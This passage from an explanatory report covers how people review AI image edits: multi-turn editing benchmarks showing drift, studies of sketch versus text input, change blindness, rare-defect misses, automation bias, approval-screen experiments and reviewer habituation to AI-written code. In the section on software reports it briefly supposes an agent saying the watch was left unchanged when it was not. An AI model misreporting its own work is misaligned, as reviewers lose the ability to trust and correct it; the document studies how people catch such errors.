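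### Eight edits later

A real job often takes more than three edits. In *MTEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 sequences of eight edits. After every edit, another AI model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, rated instruction-following and consistency from 0 to 10. For instruction-following, it compared the pictures before and after the latest edit. For consistency, it compared the latest picture with the first one, taking into account all the instructions so far.

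| Model | Instruction-following, edit 1 → edit 8 | Consistency with the first picture, edit 1 → edit 8 | Visual quality (0–5), edit 1 → edit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 → 8.83 | 9.79 → 7.51 | 4.17 → 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 → 7.99 | 9.58 → 6.80 | 4.19 → 4.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 → 7.11 | 8.72 → 5.81 | 4.22 → 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 → 6.38 | 9.60 → 4.52 | 4.27 → 3.75 |
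| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.74 → 7.45 | 9.54 → 6.42 | 4.23 → 4.33 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | 8.29 → 2.13 | 8.77 → 1.76 | 4.12 → 3.82 |

Every model in the table lost more on consistency than on instruction-following, although FLUX.1 Kontext dev dropped sharply on both. GPT Image 2's visual quality hardly changed, while its consistency fell by almost three points. This makes review harder, because the final picture can look as clean as the first and still differ from it in ways nobody requested.

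The scoring rule exaggerates the decline somewhat. If either rating drops below 6, both ratings become 0 for the rest of the sequence. GPT Image 2's final consistency score of 5.81 could therefore come from a third of the sequences scoring 0 and the rest averaging about 8.7. The rule doesn't apply to visual quality, so part of the contrast in the table comes from the scoring. Zhou and colleagues' model treats uncorrected mistakes in much the same way. In practice, a designer might fix a bad third edit and carry on.

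Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained one of the models they ranked, Qwen-Image-MTEdit. It beat the other open models but generally trailed the strongest closed ones on following instructions and preserving content. Their use of an AI judge has another weakness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that vision-language models often miss small, local differences. A judge of this kind may overlook a changed letter on a label, so the consistency scores could be too high for product photographs.

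Two other papers describe the kinds of errors behind the lost points. *FreqEdit* (2025) found that Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 Kontext severely deformed human bodies as edits accumulated, while Nano Banana kept the subject but shifted colours across the whole picture. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) followed one model through ten edits to a picture of a chef. The model kept following the instructions, but the chef's appearance began to change with the first edit, and by the tenth he looked like a different person. In another sequence, an aircraft changed position and direction.

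This kind of drift is easy to miss when looking at one step at a time. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes sequences in which each result looked highly realistic while the supposedly unedited areas gradually moved towards the textures and style the model tends to produce. A common pixel-based measure even improved as this happened. The paper's hypothesis is that repeated redrawing smoothed out the background differences that the measure picks up.

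A client who compares version 7 with version 8 may therefore correctly find nothing wrong with the latest edit, even though the watch in version 8 no longer matches the one the company sells. The client would have to compare version 8 with the original photograph to see the difference.

Many agents pair an image generator with software that evaluates the result, but that software may not catch deterioration. *Banana100* (2026) repeatedly fed Nano Banana Pro's output back into the model and found visible deterioration after about 5 to 10 steps, including in areas that no edit had targeted. Only 2 of 23 popular automatic measures of image quality detected it consistently. An agent that relies on one of the other 21 could pass a visibly damaged picture on to the next step. Chen, Wang and colleagues built their quality score from the two consistent measures, which makes the fairly stable scores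 in the table more credible. However, their eight varied edits are a milder test than repeated copying.

Many editing models receive only the latest picture and the current instruction. If a designer began with "never change the logo", such a model has no record of that rule by the fifth edit unless the software repeats it. Chen, Wang and colleagues separately test whether models follow earlier constraints over four edits. Applying each edit to the original file or to a protected layer is safer for a studio, because the model never has to reproduce its own earlier output.

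Training can reduce drift too. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a model with the same source images and instructions. One learned from sequences in which each picture was an edit of the previous one, and the other from sequences whose pictures a model had generated together on one large canvas. After eight edits, the copy trained on the canvas sequences scored 4.44 on consistency, compared with 3.84 for the other copy, though both scores are low.

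### Designers with a keyboard and a pen

A model can also miss the designer's intention because the request was unclear. Park and colleagues studied whether drawing on the picture makes requests clearer. They began with seven professional designers, who marked up pictures on a tablet with text, handwritten notes and scribbles. No AI model was running, so poor results couldn't influence which input the designers preferred. They liked text for overall style and for listing several attributes at once. They liked arrows and circles for moving and resizing things, and often combined these with text.

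The researchers then built a working prototype and tested it with 17 professional designers and 13 design students. Each participant used text only, drawing only, and both together, in varying order. In the text condition, participants used a mouse to paint over the area to edit and typed a request. In the drawing condition, they used a pen tablet. For each type of input, they had to turn a source image into a target image through seven edits: adding an object, changing a shape, adding a pattern, copying an attribute from another object, and turning, resizing and moving objects.

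Drawing was faster than typing for the last four tasks. Participants took an average of 16.9 seconds to ask for a change of orientation by drawing and 30.3 seconds by typing. For the first three tasks, there was no significant difference between drawing and typing. With both inputs, participants were significantly faster than with text alone at copying an attribute and changing orientation, but the difference for resizing and moving could have been due to chance.

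The timer ran from the participant's first keystroke or mark until they clicked "Refine Image". It measured how long people took to make a request, excluding the time they spent waiting for the result and looking at it.

| Average rating by 30 participants | Text only | Drawing only | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Time pressure | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Effort | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
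| Frustration | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Success in expressing the edit | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Support for refining step by step | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last two. The combination did best on everything except mental demand, where drawing alone was slightly better. Participants were instructed to judge how clearly they could express their edits and to disregard how the system responded, so these are ratings of the input method. The three questions about step-by-step refinement all began with "I expect". The study therefore supports the claim that designers find it easier to express edits when they can draw. It doesn't establish whether they got better pictures, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of task success or image quality.

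The pen and typing conditions also used different equipment, so some of the pen's advantage may come from the tablet. The researchers kept this difference because current tools usually pair text with a mouse.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues at the University of Melbourne got a rather different result. Nine design students invented mascots for three apps, including one for hikers. They spent 20 minutes working with text, 20 with sketches, and 20 with sketches plus short descriptive tags. They used the AI pictures as inspiration and drew their final ideas on paper.

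The students found it harder to express what they wanted by sketching alone. In the statistical model, the probability that sketching scored lower than text was 95% for conveying the direction of an idea and 98% for conveying its scope. The probability that sketching was less enjoyable was 99%. Adding tags to the sketches brought the ratings for expressing intent back to about the level of text. The students produced 68 ideas with sketches, 55 with text and 54 with sketches and tags. But with nine people, the probability that sketching increased the number of ideas was only 74%.

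Two experts judged the ideas without knowing which input had produced them and found no reliable difference in quality. Ideas from sketches with tags were probably a little less original than those from text, perhaps because a sketch and a tag together constrain the model more.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Park and colleagues asked people to correct an existing picture, and an arrow is a good way to show where something should move. The Melbourne students started from scratch, using a much older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a hidden prompt meant to keep the output rough. Several mistook the roughness for a fault. One student still thought that "if you want refinements, it's better to have sketching options", which is consistent with Park and colleagues' results.

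The Melbourne task also changes what counts as a failure. When one student drew a snail, the software turned the shell into a horn and the body into a two-legged cross between a tortoise and a bird. That would be a serious failure in a product advertisement, but it might be very useful to someone inventing a mascot. Another student praised the sketch-and-tag version because it produced what they wanted "plus extra ideas I didn't even think about".

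### Drawing, dragging and describing

The argument for more visual controls in creative software is that people can know what they want without having the words for it. Designers can point to the middle window in a row more easily than they can describe it. Some participants in Park and colleagues' study didn't know the English word for a texture they had in mind. Drawing an arrow avoids both problems. Adobe's sliders and its feature for drawing on an object are based on similar reasoning.

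Text also has advantages. One participant said a model could depict a golden retriever more accurately than she could sketch one, and another saw no reason to paint a whole sky when the word would do. When both inputs were available, 27 of the 30 participants used both to add an object, typically drawing where it should go and naming it in text. To add a pattern, 18 used only drawing. Participants tended to prefer text only when changing a shape, because they would rather write "double-decker bus" than draw one.

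The evidence that text works better for global changes is weaker than the evidence that drawing works better for spatial ones. It comes mainly from interviews and from the seven designers in the first study, who worked without a model. None of the seven timed tasks in the larger study involved a global change such as new lighting, and text wasn't significantly faster on any of them. An advantage for text is still plausible, since "make it look like dawn" is hard to express with an arrow.

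For approval, however, it matters whether a control edits pixels directly or sends a request to a model. When a designer drags a layer in a Photoshop file, the software moves that layer and leaves the others alone. When a designer draws an arrow on a flat picture, a language model may interpret the arrow and an image model may then redraw everything, even though the control looks just as direct. A slider between two generated variations has a similar weakness, because the designer controls how far to go but each position can introduce its own small changes to the watch.

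A studio can therefore choose its editing method partly by what it will have to check afterwards. If the request is to darken a strap, the studio can use a tight mask and paste the original pixels back outside it, so the reviewer only has to check the strap and its edges. A request for dawn light is meant to change the whole picture, so the reviewer has to check all of it. Describing the change in words is reasonable in that case, as long as the schedule includes time to compare the whole image with the original.

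GenTune, a system that Wen-Fan Wang and colleagues presented in 2025 for environment designers, connects elements of an image to labels in the prompt, according to Park and colleagues. If the forest scene contains a wooden sign, a reviewer could use GenTune to look up which part of the prompt the sign belongs to. But the label shows only why the sign is there, so she couldn't tell from it that the lettering had changed since the previous version.

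### Easier to steer, easier to check?

Neither Park and colleagues nor Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured whether participants noticed unrequested changes, so neither study shows whether the controls that help designers ask for changes also help them catch bad ones. Park and colleagues could have measured this, because while choosing models they found that repeated edits with FLUX.1 Kontext Pro occasionally altered unrelated parts of the picture, and they then used it for most tasks. They logged the resulting images but did not report how many such alterations occurred or how many participants saw them.

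It is reasonable to expect some benefit. A clearer request should cause fewer misunderstandings and so reduce the share of defective changes before anyone reviews them. A circle on the picture also records where the change should have happened, so a reviewer can see at once that an alteration in the opposite corner is suspect. And a designer who finds the request less tiring to make may have more attention left for the result.

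The same features could also make checking worse. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that drawing "gives you more confidence that the result will match your intentions". The prototype gave no grounds for that confidence, because it sent the image model a sentence whether or not the user drew. A designer who has just circled the strap is also likely to check the strap first, and perhaps nothing else. If requests take half as long, she may make twice as many. She would then have less time to review each result, because the total time available for review is fixed, as Naito described.

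Some of the Melbourne students did inspect their results closely, generating pictures until one resembled the image in their heads. They could also easily compare their own drawing with the AI's version, because the interface let them switch between the two. But they were looking for resemblance to an idea, and someone satisfied with the resemblance can overlook a detail in the picture that was never part of the idea.

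An experiment could settle much of this using Park and colleagues' tasks, each of which came with a target image that defined the correct result. The researchers could add an unrequested change to a known share of the results, always outside the area the designer had marked, and ask participants to accept or reject each picture. They could then compare the share of altered pictures that participants rejected (the hit rate) for text, drawing and the combination, along with the share of correct pictures rejected by mistake. A higher hit rate with drawing would show that the benefit of steering carries over to review, provided participants weren't simply rejecting more of everything. The timer would have to keep running after participants clicked "Refine Image".

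## Experiments on reviewing: do people notice what is wrong?

People comparing two versions of a picture can miss a large difference in plain view. Psychologists call this change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, produced it by alternating a photograph with an altered copy. In one pair, a railing behind some people had moved. Each version appeared for about half a second, with a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds between them. Ten participants watched until they could say what was changing.

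Participants took an average of 10.9 seconds to find a change in a part of the scene that people tend not to mention when they describe it. In some pictures they took about 50 seconds, although the change was obvious once noticed. Changes to things that people do mention took 4.7 seconds to find. Without the blank screens, participants needed an average of 0.9 seconds. Rensink and colleagues explain that an abrupt change normally looks like movement, which draws attention to the right place. The blanks hide that movement by making the whole picture flicker, so the viewer has to search the scene part by part.

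This also suggests how to check an AI edit. When a designer hides and shows an edited layer, a shifted watch crown should appear to jump. If the screen goes blank while the other version loads, she won't see the jump. Placing the versions side by side doesn't restore it. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) cites research in which change blindness persisted between neighbouring pictures and across a camera cut in a film. A review service's side-by-side view is therefore probably a weaker check than switching between two aligned versions. But if the model has redrawn the whole picture, everything may shift a little at once when she switches and hide the change that matters.

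Participants in Rensink and colleagues' experiment knew that every pair of pictures contained a change, had up to a minute to find it, and rarely misidentified it. A designer reviewing a banner doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The changes in the experiment covered about 4% of the picture on average, far more than a wrong digit on a watch face would. A designer who glanced at the banner for three seconds would miss many changes of this kind.

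In another version of the experiment, a word on the screen named part of the scene before the pictures started alternating. Participants found the change much faster if the word named the part that changed. If it named a different part, they were slightly slower, though that difference could be due to chance. An edit request probably works like one of these words. "Darken the strap" draws the reviewer's attention to the strap but not to the watch face.

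### When defects are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much more quickly that a display had no tool when tools were rare.

Reviewers can miss a rare kind of defect even when defects in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Among the 40 defective banners in the smartwatch campaign, 30 might have clumsy crops and only one a wrong price. A reviewer who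 has become good at finding bad crops may be the most likely to miss the wrong price.

Experts doing their own jobs have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

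The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Fewer false alarms would fit the usual explanation that people want more evidence before reporting something they rarely see. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but they doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists should have cared more about patients they believed were real.

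Reviewers would miss about 5 of the 40 defective banners at the laboratory miss rate and 12 at the clinical one. The earlier calculation for a better generator may therefore have underestimated the number of missed defects, because it kept the careful reviewer's hit rate at 80% even as defects became rarer. A better generator would still help if the hit rate fell to 70%, because the reviewer would miss 4 or 5 of the 15 remaining defects, compared with 8 of the original 40.

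Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which either 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another cause, a habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. The cause affects which remedy makes sense. An undo button could help a designer who clicked too soon and immediately realised it, but it wouldn't help one whose attention had drifted.

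Checking a banner also differs from searching for tools or tumours. A radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like, while a designer has to look for anything that might be wrong, which is probably harder. However, a second strap is much easier to recognise than an early cancer once somebody looks at it.

### Spotting an edit without the original

A client often sees only the finished banner. Nightingale and colleagues tested how well people spot alterations when they see only the finished image, using photographs that one of the researchers had altered by hand. In one photograph, she had removed two links between the columns of a bridge tower. In the first experiment, 707 people each judged ten photographs online, half of them altered, with no time limit. They correctly identified 60% of the altered photographs and wrongly judged 28% of the originals to be altered.

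Participants who suspected an alteration then had to point to it on a grid of nine squares. They located 45% of the alterations, compared with the 24% expected from guessing. Many people therefore sensed that something was wrong without knowing what. A client in that position might reject a banner but couldn't tell the designer what to fix.

People were better at detecting physically impossible changes, such as a building with distorted angles, than plausible ones, such as whitened teeth. But they can miss impossible changes too. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments in which people detected larger errors more often but still did poorly overall. If an agent moved a watch but not its shadow, a client could easily miss the mistake.

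Recent experiments with AI edits give similar results. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested 153 people from ten countries, who looked at one picture at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-edited. They recognised 63.8% of the pictures in which a model had filled in a masked area, and wrongly judged 28.4% of the real photographs to be AI-edited. They recognised only 56.2% of the edits when the software had put the original pixels back outside the mask. Apparently the faint traces that a model leaves across the whole picture had helped them recognise the edits.

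Pasting the original pixels back is still good practice for a studio, but it makes the edit a little harder to spot for anyone who sees only the finished picture.

People can look at an edit without recognising it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used webcams to track the eyes of 59 people while they judged whether AI had modified a picture. The edits replaced objects with plausible or implausible substitutes of the same size, such as a cat or a toaster in place of a dog. An automated check removed edits with visible rendering faults so that participants couldn't rely on poor image quality.

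Participants looked at the edited area in 81% of trials with an edit, but Deng's counts of correct answers suggest that they recognised only about half of the edits. Large edits took up 60% of their viewing time and small ones 16%. Recognition depended mainly on whether the new object made sense, and an implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. With 59 participants and imprecise webcam tracking, this is a pilot study, but the result matters for product pictures because reviewers may miss a plausible error, such as a wrong buckle in a realistic style.

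Experience with AI images may not help much either. *CannyEdit* (2025) tested its own editing method on 137 people, 41 of whom had training or experience in AI-generated content. Shown one real picture and one edited picture, participants without that background picked out the edited one 49.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Experienced participants did so 42.0% of the time. Both groups did better with other editing methods, identifying the edited pictures between 76% and 89% of the time. The test used only successful edits, so it shows how good the method's best work looks but is weak evidence of the quality of its average output.

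All of these experiments used still pictures, and they tested whether people could notice edits, which is slightly different from a reviewer's task. A designer already knows that AI edited the banner, and if nobody can see the edit, it has usually worked. But an AI that can make a requested change hard to notice can also do this with a change nobody requested. The results apply best to someone who has neither the original picture nor the request, such as many clients at final sign-off.

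### When the software says the work is fine

In the experiments so far, the software did not assess the picture, but a creative agent usually reports on its own work. It might state, for example, that it replaced the background and left the watch unchanged. A reviewer who accepts a false report makes an error of commission, which means following incorrect information. If the agent mentions no problem and the reviewer therefore doesn't look for one, she makes an error of omission.

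In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias in terms of attention. Hossain and colleagues draw on that review when they warn that a summary nobody can verify encourages people to rely on it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says people follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or believe the system's judgment is better than their own. The report adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

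In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors. Many creative tools also make correcting an error take more effort than accepting it. If an edit goes straight into the file, keeping it takes no work, but correcting it takes another request and another wait.

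Automation bias was much less of a problem in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants first identified something themselves by matching patterns against a guide, then saw an AI system's recommendation. One group abandoned their own answer for a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and the other did so 3.9% of the time. In both groups, people were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. A designer with the same tendency might dismiss a correct warning that a logo had changed.

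A literature review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), offers one explanation for such differences. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence gave experts tasks from their own field. The review suggests that much of the bias came from participants who had no reason to check the recommendations properly.

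That is fairly good news for studios, since a designer whose name is on the work has both knowledge and a stake in it. But experts still miss things, as the radiologists who overlooked cancers in the clinic did. Deng also cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. Expertise seems to help people resist bad advice more than it helps them notice something rare or unexpected, although this comparison combines experiments with very different tasks.

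The usual way of measuring automation bias is also poorly suited to image editing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes counting cases where someone makes a correct judgment and then drops it because of a wrong AI output. The cadets and the public had their own answers to defend, but a designer waiting for a generated forest has none because she doesn't know what the picture will look like. The small effect among the cadets may therefore be a poor guide to how readily she would accept a mistake.

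### Remedies that cost time, and some that don't work

Making people look longer or more completely has a poor record of helping them find rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at made no difference, and neither did splitting each display into two halves. A compulsory delay before answering did not remove the problem. Recording participants on video improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. The evidence on using two searchers is mixed. Disabling a platform's accept button for five seconds would annoy users, and these results give little reason to expect that it would reduce mistakes.

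One group of researchers asked people which item most resembled a target, instead of whether a target was present. This removed the rare-target effect, but people named a suspect in every display. When other researchers then asked whether the suspect was a target, the effect came back. A studio could likewise ask reviewers to mark the most doubtful spot in every banner, but someone would still have to decide whether that spot was a defect.

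Nightingale and colleagues' second experiment shows a possible drawback of asking people to search harder. All 659 participants had to point to the part of every photograph most likely to have been altered, even if they thought the photograph was genuine. On average, they spent 14 seconds longer on each photograph than participants in the first experiment. They recognised slightly more of the altered photographs (65%) but also suspected 42% of the originals. The two experiments used different photographs, so the new instruction may not have caused these differences.

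#### Planting defects on purpose

Becker and colleagues had more success by adding targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. The researchers then added 50 displays and told the students after each one whether they had answered correctly. For 50 students, every added display contained a T, and the researchers scattered these displays among the real ones. The other 52 got the added displays in a single block, and only half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets, with hardly any extra false alarms. They also took about 9% longer to decide that a display had no target.

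In a later experiment, 32 students searched for two letters while the researchers tracked their eyes. The hit rate for real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when planted targets were present. The students looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but they didn't inspect more of the display.

This has a serious drawback for creative work. In another experiment, with 160 students, planting one letter did not help the students detect a second letter that the researchers never planted. A studio that planted only second straps would probably catch more second straps but no more wrong prices. It could plant a mixture of errors, but each kind would then appear less often, and the benefit for a letter shrank as its share of the planted targets fell.

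The method also adds a lot of reviewing time. The students with the eye tracker searched 50 planted displays alongside 150 real ones. At that ratio, a studio would have to add about 333 defective banners to a batch of 1,000, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take almost three hours. With the same rise in hit rate, reviewers would catch about three more of the 40 real defects. Planting fewer would take less time but might not work as well, because Becker and colleagues conclude that the method works by making targets seem more common.

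Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that an earlier team tried. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better for sensitivity than having two people screen the images.

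Planting a small number of defects can still be a useful way to measure reviewers, because a hit rate can't be calculated when nobody knows which changes are defective. Becker and colleagues describe a similar system already used in airports, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have detected one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

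#### Deciding first

Sterz and colleagues, like Green, mention a remedy in which people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. *What is Human in Judgment?* used that order and found little automation bias, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the order may not be the reason. In a 2021 paper that Hossain and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce overreliance.

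A designer can't decide every detail of a generated picture in advance, but she could write down what must not change, such as the side the crown is on, the lettering of the logo and the price. The list would also give her something to look for, as the correct word did for Rensink and colleagues' participants. This applies the experiments to a task they didn't include. Writing the list takes a few minutes per campaign, and it won't help with a defect she didn't think to include.

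An AI can also withhold its advice when it is unsure, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. According to its full title, the technique reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The creative equivalent would be an automatic checker that comments only on edits it is confident about. Users might reasonably but wrongly take a missing comment to mean that an edit is fine.

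#### Explanations and better approval screens

Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the result easier to check. They also cite an experiment in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but gave them false confidence. An agent's account of its steps, such as the expandable view in Premiere, may therefore reassure an editor without helping her find the mistake. A link that opens the changed frame beside the original would be more useful, because she could check the agent's claim herself.

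Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of giving reviewers more facts separately from the effect of arranging those facts well. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each person judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score (higher is worse) |
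|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could have been anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Participants distinguished safe from unsafe changes better with the last screen than with the short description, rather than simply rejecting more of everything. The formula for sensitivity gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the last screen.

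The last screen shows the user's instruction as originally worded, the exact action and the combined effect of the earlier steps. It doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one. For the smartwatch campaign, it might show "don't change the logo", followed by a note that the thirty files for export contain a logo the model redrew in step two. Each statement would link to its evidence.

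This screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description. For a designer approving thirty advertisements one by one, that would add about eight and a half minutes, a small delay compared with reprinting them. The higher workload score is a bigger concern over a long day. Reviewers also rejected more harmless requests. The screen didn't help when the violation depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence screen.

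The system behind such a screen also has to be right. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. In image editing, for example, a record of the agent's steps can show that it ran a background edit, but finding out that the edit also moved the crown requires comparing the pictures.

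### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Participants in these experiments usually know there may be something to find. Nightingale and colleagues asked people whether each photograph had been altered, and the typical participant in the first experiment spent 30 seconds deciding. A designer in a studio may open the same picture to check whether the slogan fits, and never think about the watch.

Defects are also far more common in these experiments than in everyday production work. Nightingale and colleagues altered half their photographs, and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made diagrams, with errors in one, three or five of the ten diagrams they saw. Even the lowest of those rates, 10%, is two and a half times the 4% in the banner example. Because people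 become much worse at finding targets when they are rare, the hit rates in these experiments probably overstate the share of defects that people catch in everyday production work.

Participants also have no client waiting, and they can reject a picture with one click. In a studio, rejecting one can mean another round of edits and a missed deadline. The annotation experiment suggests that people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort, so this difference could also make laboratory results too optimistic. The effect of deadlines is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias.

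Other differences favour the studio. Many participants were students or unpaid volunteers, and the people judging photographs had no original for comparison. A professional designer knows the product, can zoom in and can open the source file, so she may do better on the banners she actually inspects. But most of the experiments lasted a single session and can't show whether she still opens the source file after six months of good results. Records of approvals in everyday work give better evidence on that.

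Evans and colleagues came closest to testing reviewers under normal conditions. A studio could copy their method by slipping a few banners with known defects into the ordinary queue over several months and counting how many the reviewers rejected. Evans and colleagues had to give each planted mammogram a fictitious name and patient record, and keep it out of the official results. A studio would need a similarly reliable way to stop a planted banner from reaching the public if a reviewer approved it.

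## Records of approvals in use

Software projects keep unusually complete records of who approved what. A programmer or an AI agent usually proposes a change to shared code through a pull request, which shows the altered lines so that others can comment, ask for corrections or approve the change. The website that hosts the code stores each response with a name and a time. Nearly all the detailed public records of people approving AI work therefore concern software agents. Creative platforms may well keep comparable logs, but none appears to have published how often its users accept, undo or regenerate an edit, or how long they look at a picture before accepting it.

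Public collections of AI images mostly leave out images that users rejected. *Civiverse* (2024) draws on CivitAI, a site where people make and share AI images. Users posted more than 6.5 million images there between October 2023 and April 2024. The dataset could include only posted images, so it lacks those that users generated and discarded. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports an average of 76.6 repeated prompts per user on the same site. Some users were presumably trying again after a bad result, but others may have liked the first image and wanted more.

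A few small studies logged what people did with AI suggestions. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), participants accepted, without modification, an average of 35% of the controls an AI proposed for editing a picture. In *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026), architecture students kept, annotated or built on 62.8% of the generated images in one session and 68.3% in another, with eight students in each. The two studies defined acceptance differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

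Rejection isn't always final. In *HistoryPalette* (2025), three creative professionals reused earlier alternatives for an average of 38.8% of what they added to a composition and generated the rest. A platform that counted every unused picture as a rejection would have miscounted some that they later used. These professionals were all exploring ideas rather than approving a late version of a finished advertisement.

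### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people become less careful with AI-written code as they review more of it. It uses records from public software projects to which agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted changes during 2025. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these changes and together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

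The researchers compared the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. About half the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

These rates look low because reviewers can comment without approving or rejecting a change, and Yu and colleagues counted such reviews as non-approvals. A change may receive several comments before someone approves it. A 30% approval rate here therefore doesn't mean reviewers rejected 70% of the code, and it can't be compared directly with the share of banners that a studio accepts.

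Yu and colleagues also put the reviews in order of the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

| | First tenth of experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviewer only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

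The rise across the tenths is larger, at 14.5 percentage points, but the comparison between halves is more reliable. It is unclear from the paper's description whether the last tenth comes mostly from the busiest reviewers, who might have been more lenient from the start.

The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 hours in a person's early period to 13.5 hours in the later one. Reviewers didn't necessarily spend more time reading, since the delay is also long when a reviewer ignores a request until the next morning and then approves it in a minute.

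Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects to find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In January, reviewers approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones (30.7% versus 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving AI-written changes about 10 percentage points more often. This comparison covers the reviewers as a group, because only 26 people had enough reviews to compare individually.

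### Trust, backlog or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have sensibly come to trust the agents' code more after learning from experience that it was good. They may have had a growing backlog, which delayed their reviews and pushed them towards approval. Or they may have become habituated and approved by reflex.

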